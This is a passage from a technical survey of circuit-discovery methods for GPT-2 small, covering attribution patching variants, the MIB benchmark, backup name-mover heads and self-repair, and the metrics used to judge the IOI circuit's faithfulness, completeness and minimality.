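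The details of the averaging mattered less than the example above might suggest. Three steps worked about as well as five, and averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts matched EAP-IG on every task but verb agreement. A newer variant, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line between the prompts with a path that adapts to the model to avoid stretches where the gradient is flat. Seth and colleagues estimate that EAP-GP takes roughly twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, and they recommend EAP-IG as the default.

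### Why overlap is a poor guide

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how well it recovered published circuits. Hanna and colleagues showed that this can be misleading. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the handmade IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The equivalent circuit for greater-than reached 51%. A circuit can include nearly all the right heads and still fail because it lacks one vital edge, such as the edge into MLP 0.

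The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks and found that overlap and faithfulness were strongly related, with a correlation of 0.86 for shared components. Much of that correlation comes from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything. The circuits for countries and categories had an overlap of 0.58 (components in both, divided by components in either). The categories circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the countries task, but the countries circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the categories task, a difference that no symmetric measure of overlap could predict.

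This weakens the claim that EAP is better than ACDC more than it weakens the case for EAP itself. Bhaskar and colleagues got a poor IOI circuit from a quick gradient method, which is another reason to check what a circuit does as well as which parts it shares with an older circuit.

### Relevance patching

A nonzero gradient can also be misleading, because it describes only very small changes. GPT-2's normalisation steps, for example, divide the residual stream by a measure of its spread, so a large patch changes the divisor as well as the contents. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The score is the change in a component's output multiplied by this coefficient, and computing it still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

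In practice, the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants:

- in a normalisation step, the divisor
- in an attention head, the attention weights
- in an MLP neuron that computes xΦ(x), where Φ(x) rises from 0 to 1, the factor Φ(x)

The rule for neurons replaces the slope of the curve at x with the slope of a straight line from the origin to the curve at x. In the flat-topped example, that line runs from 0 to a height of 1 at an activation of 3, so its slope is 1/3. The estimated effect is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct because the corrupted value happens to be 0. If the corrupted value were 2, the ordinary gradient would correctly give an effect of 0, but this rule would give 1/3.

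Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. In GPT-2 small, the improvement from relevance patching was clearest in the residual stream and at MLP 0, where attribution patching is known to be unreliable.

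The gains were smaller for attention outputs, which may be partly due to the rule for attention. This rule holds the attention weights constant in the backward pass, so the estimate leaves out a head's effect on where later heads attend. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly through this effect.

### Correcting for curvature

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the slope itself changes along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add it to the estimate. With δ = a′ − a,

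estimated effect = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. If the metric were the square of an activation, a move from 3 to 0 would lower it by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the first term gives a fall of 18, and the second term adds back 9. A program can calculate the second term with one extra backward pass and never has to build H.

Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), and a correction based on the component's curvature was worse than no correction.

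They also use the second term as a warning. Their reliability score is |½ δᵀHδ| divided by the size of the first-order estimate, so a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. For large patches, they split the change into K smaller steps and correct each one. Their error measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 small:

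| Method | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.1% | 44.1% |
| One second-order correction | 12.0% | 33.8% |
| Five corrected steps | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time, ten steps | 3.3% | 33.0% |

On IOI, attribution patching put 19 of the 20 most important heads in its top 20, and the corrected version found all 20. The uncorrected version missed head 4.11, which exact patching ranked seventh. It underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head.) On greater-than, five corrected steps raised the overlap between the estimated and true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%.

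The correction assumes that the metric curves smoothly. In the flat-topped example, both the slope and the curvature are zero at 3, so a single correction still gives 0. Zhang and Wang's procedure would at least flag this result, because it treats an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. The correction also takes more computation than patching the head directly, which takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. By their accounting, the single correction takes two backward passes per head for each prompt, and five corrected steps take ten. There seems to be little reason to use the correction for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, though the finding about where the error comes from is still useful.

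### Doing without corrupted prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, assumes that the gradients for several wordings of the same prompt share whatever the task requires and differ in whatever is peculiar to each wording. It has three stages:

1. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases.
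2. Within each layer, take the heads and the MLP separately. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the averaged gradients.
3. Score each component by multiplying two numbers: how consistently the gradients in its group point the same way across prompts, and the component's share of the main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

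In GPT-2 small this ranks 168 units, made up of 144 heads and two weight matrices from each of the 12 MLPs. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and related methods across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the ten top-ranked heads were all in the published circuit.

That result shows few false positives, but it doesn't cover the other 16 heads in the circuit, and it measures only overlap. The paper's main test replaces the activations of the top-ranked units with corrupted ones and records how quickly performance falls. This test still needs corrupted prompts, and it shows whether the chosen units are necessary, not whether they could do the task alone. The method ranks components rather than edges, and it uses only each head's value and output weights, leaving out the query and key weights that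 determine where the head attends. It looks most useful for tasks where a matched corrupted prompt is hard to write.

### A common test

Each of these studies used its own prompts and measures. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides a common test with four tasks and four language models. It tests GPT-2 small only on IOI, because the model can hardly do the other tasks (it scores 6% on simple multiple-choice questions about colours).

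The benchmark scores a method and not a single circuit. It asks for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculates the faithfulness of each:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. The benchmark plots f against the share of edges and computes two measures from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

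CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. If one method's circuits matched the model at every size, f would always be 1, giving a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. If another method left out the heads that work against the right answer, f might be about 1.4 at nearly every size. Its CPR would then be about 1.4, which is better, and its CMD about 0.4, which is worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding what makes a model perform well and CMD for explaining everything the model does.

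These are the CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Method | CMD |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts or activations | 0.03 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 |
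| Information flow routes (no patching) | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.75 |

Methods that choose whole components do badly because including a component means including all its outgoing edges, which makes the circuit large. The top four rows are too close to rank, and CMD may overstate how well those methods work. It weights each range of circuit sizes by its share of the horizontal axis, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges determine 80% of the score. A method whose circuits failed completely at up to 2% of the edges and were perfect from 5% onwards would also score about 0.03. This may explain why EAP does so well here even though Hanna and colleagues found that the faithfulness of its IOI circuits levelled off at about 0.6. Their circuits had at most 1,000 edges, or about 3% of the model's edges.

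The methods differ more clearly on the other models. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG scored 0.02. Across all the tasks and models, EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average on both measures. Exact patching did worse on the same Qwen test, scoring 0.49, perhaps because it takes so much computation that it was run on fewer prompts, but also because it tests edges one at a time and so can't show the effect of removing thousands together.

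*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD gives worse results to methods that find harmful components. These components have large scores, so they enter the circuit early, which lowers f and raises CMD. The objection is fair for small circuits, where a negative name mover might be added before the heads it normally counteracts. It is weaker for larger circuits, because the full model also contains negative name movers, and a circuit without them would overshoot the model's performance.

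*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that the competition's best entry combined three EAP-based methods with a version of edge pruning initialized from existing scores. This entry had the lowest CMD and the highest CPR on the leaderboard.

Combining methods may help because different methods can find very different circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and relevance patching on six tasks in five newer models. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Whether a component is included in a circuit may therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task, though low overlap doesn't prove that either circuit is unfaithful.

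For GPT-2 small, there is little reason to rely on the estimates alone. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain, which improved the results on their docstring task. If EAP-IG replaced EAP and narrowed the candidates to 1,000 edges, ACDC would need at most about 1,000 runs instead of 32,491, and each edge ACDC kept would have passed a direct test.

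## Heads that compensate when others are removed

Most methods for ranking components change one at a time and measure the effect. In GPT-2 small, this can make an important head look unimportant, because other heads compensate when it is removed.

Wang and colleagues discovered this compensation while checking whether they had found every name mover in the IOI circuit. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. They repeated their path patching with the three heads ablated and found that heads that had contributed little before were now the main source of the answer. The two negative name movers also did less harm, and one of them, 10.7, now helped.

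### The eight backup name movers

To choose which of these heads to include in the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept those that changed the logit difference by more than 2% after the ablation and weren't already in another class. They called this choice arbitrary and reported that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Before the ablation, the eight heads behaved in four different ways:

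| Heads | Main attention from the last position | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Indirect object, like the name movers | The indirect object |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Indirect object and S1 equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | S1 | Mostly the subject |
| 9.7 | S2 | Apparently the subject of the clause |

Only half of the backup name movers look like spare copies of the originals. Removing the name movers can't change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because these heads run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0. It can alter only how later parts of the model process those outputs.

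The name "backup" fits these heads only on IOI prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The same heads began copying names on IOI prompts when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers read.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how misleading single ablations are when other heads compensate. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone did little to identify the backups. It placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time,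 compared with 50% by chance.

### The dropout explanation

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model that relied on a single head would do badly whenever dropout removed that head, so training might favour having other heads that can take over.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues later showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that dropout isn't necessary for compensation. They removed whole attention layers and found that other layers compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout could still make the effect stronger. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout were easier to edit than those trained with it, but this is only a weak hint, because editing a model is a different operation from ablating a head.

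### Copy suppression

One cause of the compensation is now well understood. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what head 10.7 does across ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because that word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper calls this copy suppression.

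They tested the description in three ways. First, they sampled from the 5% of predictions that head 10.7 affected most, on text from an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. In 80% of these cases, the same earlier token was among the ten most strongly predicted at the head's input, the two that the head attended to most, and the ten whose logits it lowered most.

Second, they looked at the head's weights. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.72%, a query built from the prediction of the token matches that token's own key better than any other token's key.

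Third, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's logit. They then compared the result with removing the head's direct effect on the logits altogether:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the KL divergence from the original model when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the divergence when the head's whole direct effect is removed. The share was 76.9% averaged over ordinary text, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most. These figures leave out the head's effects through later components, though most of its effect on the model's training loss is direct. They also don't show what determines how strongly the head suppresses a given token.

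Copy suppression accounts for the odd behaviour of 10.7 in IOI. Normally the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the head does less harm. To measure how much this matters, McDougall and colleagues recorded each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) and after it (y):

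share of compensation from head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summed over all later heads i

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39%.

The backup name movers work differently. They attend more to a name when the name movers that copy it are removed. McDougall and colleagues expected both kinds of head to respond to the direction in the residual stream that represents a prediction of "Mary". But when they removed only that direction from the later heads' input, most backups barely changed. The backups must respond to something else in the name movers' output, which nobody has identified.

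Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, 11.10 has less left to suppress. If 10.7 is ablated, 11.10 suppresses the token more, so ablating 10.7 alone understates its effect.

### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Some of the compensation involves no other head at all. Rushing and Nanda measured it on ordinary text by comparing two quantities:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on that logit

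If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was partial and erratic. Removing the same head might cause a lot of self-repair on one token and none on the next, and on some tokens removing the head improved the prediction.

One source is the last normalisation step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the number that the step divides by falls from S to S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing but this step comes after the head, then

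change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the normalisation scale before the head is removed to the scale after, is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Across many heads in later layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this as a rough indication.

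The effect should be much smaller in IOI experiments that measure the logit difference. Rescaling multiplies the difference by the same factor as each logit, so a 2% increase adds only about 0.07 to a difference of 3.56. Gong and colleagues checked this more directly by holding the normalisation factors at their original values. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects, so rescaling can't explain most of their response.

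Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. A few neurons often account for much of this cancellation on any one token, but which neurons do so varies between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

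### Finding backups by joint ablation

Gong and colleagues turned the problem into a search method. The experimenter supplies a set of heads already known to do the job, such as the three name movers. The method then measures how much more each remaining head matters once that set is gone:

1. Run the intact model, then ablate each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate the known heads together and record the new logits.
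3. With the known heads still removed, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. The search therefore doesn't require labels for the correct name. Testing all 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 runs over the prompts and no gradient computation.

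This ranking put a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best attribution method that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact model alone. They also got 93% from the intact model by ranking heads on how closely their output size tracked the name movers'. But the top eight heads from that ranking were a poorer match for the documented backups when removed along with the name movers.

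When Gong and colleagues applied their method to other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, its figure dropped to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. But the method's top eight included only four of the eight documented backups, so its list still needs checking.

Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the eight documented backups instead lowered it by a further 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the random result varied widely. Adding the top eight to a circuit without backups also made the circuit respond to the loss of the name movers more like the full model does, as the completeness criterion requires.

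For scores based on a head's effect, comparing the two states seems to matter more than the exact measure. Gong and colleagues got 93.8% by subtracting one set of gradient-based estimates from another. An even simpler measure, the change in each head's direct effect on the logit difference, reached 97.1%, which is unsurprising because Wang and colleagues had used much the same measure to pick the backups.

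### Repair or a standing counterweight

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the compensating components are already coupled to the ones they appear to repair. On their account, a component that normally opposes the name movers will oppose them less when their signal weakens, which looks like a repair when the name movers are ablated.

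An ordinary ablation can't separate the two accounts, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the name movers' signal gradually. They paired IOI prompts that differ only in that the two names are swapped, and moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 from their values on one prompt towards their values on the other. The parameter λ is 1 at the original values, 0 at the halfway point, where the signal favours neither name, and −1 at the other prompt's values.

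At each setting they measured how much every later head contributed to the right answer. A dormant head should contribute nothing extra until the signal has weakened past some point, and then start to rise. A head with a standing coupling should follow a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the head's contribution at the halfway point and γ is the strength of the coupling. A negative γ means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call such a head a counterweight. They fitted the line to 300 pairs of prompts for the ten heads that they tested in layers 10 and 11:

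| Head | Role in the published circuit | γ | Follows a line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No clear response |
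| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No clear response |

The contributions of seven heads each follow a line with a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues left two settings out of the fit, λ = ½ and λ = −½, and 38 of the 40 average contributions at those settings were within two standard errors of the lines' predictions. Head 11.10, the exception in the table, also followed a line once they held head 10.7 fixed, which had been absorbing much of the change.

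This is good evidence against a sudden switch, and some of Gong and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. The documented backups were already adding 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation, whereas dormant heads would have started near zero. The backups' contribution rose to 1.68 afterwards, and their response grew as more of the name movers were removed.

The case that these heads oppose the name movers is much weaker, except for head 10.7. A head that helps a little in the intact model and helps more as the name movers weaken also has a negative slope, so the slope alone doesn't show that a head works against the right answer. "Backup" is a reasonable name for a head that behaves this way. In Gong and colleagues' freezing test, the logit difference falls when these heads can't change their outputs, and that result holds whether the heads are backups or opponents.

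The two studies also removed slightly different things. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names, which preserves whatever the name movers write on both prompts. That might include a signal that some head has already copied a name. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation by default, which removes such a signal too. If 10.1 and 10.6 respond to it, Ahmad and colleagues' test would not detect this. This possibility is more plausible because McDougall and colleagues found that most backups don't depend on the direction for "Mary".

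The evidence for straight lines is also limited, because the two extra settings lie between ones already in the fit, and a gentle curve might predict them equally well. The count of seven heads with a reliable slope depends on the choice of reference. With the alternative that Ahmad and colleagues tried, all ten heads had one. The safest reading is that most of the compensation in IOI is gradual, and that the part due to 10.7 is the release of suppression that was already present.

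### Joint ablations to run before ruling out a head

A small effect from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head is irrelevant. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a reasonable set of further tests would be:

- **Remove 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, then ablate the head again.** If its effect grows, it may be a backup. In another task, the heads to remove are those already known to write the answer.
- **Remove the known heads and hold the candidate at its original output.** A further fall in performance shows that its change in behaviour was compensating for the loss.
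- **Ablate 10.7 and 11.10 together as well as separately.** Each can look less important than it is while the other is free to respond.
- **Repeat the first test with other classes removed,** such as the S-inhibition or induction heads, since a head might back up an earlier step.

The last test is the least reliable. Gong and colleagues tried their score on four classes of head. It agreed with the freezing test in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

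It's better to remove the known heads as a group than to remove them one at a time alongside each candidate, because when only one name mover is missing, the other two can still supply the answer. Gong and colleagues' pairwise version ranked the backups almost as well, at 92.7%, but needed 567 runs instead of 283.

The choice of ablation matters here too. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which can change the size of the residual stream the most, and suggest holding the normalisation factors fixed. For mean ablation, Ahmad and colleagues found that head 9.6's average output lay outside the range between its values on the two prompts for 40% of prompt pairs, so the ablation moved the head's output further than exchanging the names would have. Using an output from a matched prompt avoids this.

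Rushing and Nanda point out that partial compensation rarely hides a very important component, because a large effect is still large after it shrinks by a third. Compensation is most likely to make a search miss heads whose effects are near its cut-off, where a small reduction can exclude them.

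## Scoring how well a circuit reproduces the model

Backup heads make a circuit hard to judge, because a circuit can leave them out and still match the full model's output. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their IOI circuit against three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant to the task.

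All three criteria use F, the average logit difference over IOI prompts. F(C) is the average when every head outside circuit C is mean-ablated, and F(M) is the full model's average, 3.56. If K is a set of heads, C \ K is the circuit with those heads ablated too, and M \ K is the full model with only those heads ablated.

### Faithfulness

faithfulness error = |F(M) − F(C)|

The error for the 26-head circuit is 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's logit difference is therefore about 3.10, which is 87% of the model's.

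Wang and colleagues built a baseline circuit half that size, and it does no worse. It contains the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It leaves out the negative name movers, the backup name movers and the fuzzy heads, yet its faithfulness error is only 0.1. Faithfulness alone therefore doesn't justify including the other 13 heads. Some of them raise the logit difference and others lower it, so leaving them all out may barely change the total, even if each one matters to how the model works.

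### Completeness

A circuit is complete if the following score is small for every set K of heads inside it:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

In other words, the circuit and the model must stay alike when both lose the same heads.

Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so either can do the task alone. Say the logit difference is 3 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. The circuit C₁ is perfectly faithful, since F(M) and F(C₁) are both 3. But if K is all of C₁, removing it leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The incompleteness score is therefore 3, which shows that the circuit is missing C₂.

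A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They tried ten random subsets and each class of heads in turn, which all gave small scores. They also ran a greedy search, which builds the subset K one head at a time. At each step it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one whose removal has the largest effect.

The greedy search found sets of heads with scores of up to 3.09. With the highest-scoring set removed from both, the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the model's full preference for the right name, which is 3.56. The search may have missed worse sets, because the published pseudocode picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score rather than the one that most widens the gap between circuit and model.

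Wang and colleagues listed four of these sets but could not interpret them, because each mixes heads from several classes. The smallest consists of heads 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7. All four include a previous-token head, an induction head and at least one head that writes to the logits. Perhaps the model has another way of detecting the repeated name that the circuit lacks, but four sets are too few to establish this.

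The 13-head baseline fails the easier tests too. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, the full model often did much better than the baseline. For instance, removing the name movers leaves the baseline with no heads to write the answer, while the model still has its backups. The greedy search, which is the hardest test, gave both circuits similarly large scores, so neither passes it. The evidence for completeness is therefore that the 26-head circuit beats the baseline on the easier tests.

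### Minimality

A circuit is minimal if, for every head v in it, there is some set K of the other heads that makes this score large:

minimality(v) = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The score measures how much removing v changes the circuit's performance after K has been removed. Removing K first keeps a redundant head from looking unnecessary. In the example of two parallel chains, suppose the circuit contains both. Removing one head from C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works. If K is the whole of C₂, removing the same head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.

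These are five of the 26 results for IOI:

| Head v | Heads removed first (K) | Logit difference before removing v | After | Change | Size as share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 | 10% |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | −0.77 | 22% |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 | 26% |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 | 6% |
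| 9.0 (backup) | All other name movers, including backups, and both negative ones | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 | 1% |

In the first row K is empty, so the starting value should be that of the whole circuit. The faithfulness result implies 3.10, but the row gives 2.62, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The difference between the two values in a row is more reliable than the values themselves, because both presumably come from the same set-up. Whatever lowered one probably lowered the other by a similar amount, so that much of the error cancels. Subtracting 2.26 from 3.10 rather than from 2.62 would more than double the apparent effect of head 9.9.

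Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's 3.56, and Wang and colleagues concluded that none was irrelevant. The test is lenient because each head has to pass for only one choice of K, and it ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 is supposed to raise the logit difference, but removing it after the other two name movers also raises the difference, presumably because later heads compensate.

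In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a further weakness. A circuit might contain a node A that does the task alone and two other nodes that always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either of the two ruins the result, so the three-node circuit counts as minimal, even though both could be removed together without changing the result. The IOI circuit has a similar problem. Each of the 13 heads missing from the baseline passed the minimality test, yet removing all 13 together does not make the circuit less faithful.

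The same toy model shows that the label "incomplete" can be misleading. A circuit of A and the +1 node gives the wrong output, so it fails the completeness test with K empty, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. Niels and Iván point out that faithfulness is the case of completeness where K is empty, so any unfaithful circuit is also incomplete, whether it has too few parts or too many.

### Later versions of the criteria

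Recent papers often keep these names but run simpler tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores faithfulness on the same scale as *MIB*. To measure completeness, it ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and its completeness is 0 because the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

In Wang and colleagues' terms, this version of completeness tests only the case where K is the entire circuit C. It would catch the missing chain in the OR example and needs no search over subsets. But faithfulness tests only the case where K is empty, so neither measure covers the sets in between, where the greedy search found the IOI circuit's worst failures.

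Even the simpler test, ablating the circuit, can reveal gaps that a faithfulness score misses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts. Fourteen reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit cut the right token's probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. In some of the others, the circuit reproduced the prediction, but the rest of the model could still give the right token much of its original probability without it.

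The measure of minimality has changed too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the fraction of the model's edges that a circuit contains. This is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't test whether each edge is necessary.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

The figure of 87% for IOI depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that an experimenter has to make:

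| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons or learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean or a value from another prompt | Mean over three-name prompts |
| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones | Specified positions |
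| Direction | Disrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | Disrupt a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, including those of IOI and greater-than, and no two had made the same six choices.

The direction and the set together determine which result counts as a success:

| Prompt | Activations replaced | What should happen if the circuit is right |
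|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit's, with corrupted values | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit's, with clean values | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Everything else's, with corrupted values | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Everything else's, with clean values | The behaviour stays absent |

Disrupting every edge outside the circuit in a clean run is a stricter test of whether the circuit is sufficient than restoring the circuit's heads in a corrupted run. Both should end with the behaviour intact, but when the heads are restored, their clean outputs can also travel along edges that aren't part of the circuit. Disrupting those edges prevents this.

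### What happened to the 87%

Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the IOI circuit and measured the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered. When the model favours the right name, a score of 100% means that the circuit favours it equally strongly, and a higher score means that the circuit favours it more strongly. At 0% the circuit favours neither name, and below 0% it favours the wrong one.

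A higher score isn't always better. At 150%, the circuit would have a logit difference of about 5.3, compared with the model's 3.56. That is a 50% error, larger than the original 13%. *Sparse Transformer* notes that this can happen when the parts outside the circuit lower the logit difference on balance, because ablating them then raises it.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This left every connection between heads inside the circuit intact, including ones missing from their diagram, such as the direct edges from the previous-token heads to the name movers. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Miller and colleagues ablated every edge not in the diagram, still treating token positions separately, and the median faithfulness score rose well above 100%. In a blog post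 about the paper, they reported an average close to 150%. This is the most worrying of their results, because the edge test matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

Resample ablation, which used values from individual three-name prompts instead of means, gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation.

**All token positions.** Scores were consistently lower when they ablated at every position instead of only at the positions that the circuit's definition specifies.

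Faithfulness rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to calculate the averages, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%. Miller and colleagues suggest that an average over a few prompts still contains information about particular wrong names, which a larger sample would average out. A different sample size might also explain why the minimality results start from 2.62, though nobody has confirmed this.

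Scores were higher when the subject came first, as in "John and Mary … John", than when the indirect object did, and a single percentage for both orders hides this difference. The difference is consistent with what Franco, Rohr and their colleagues later found, that GPT-2 small uses somewhat different circuits for the two orders.

### Averaging before or after dividing

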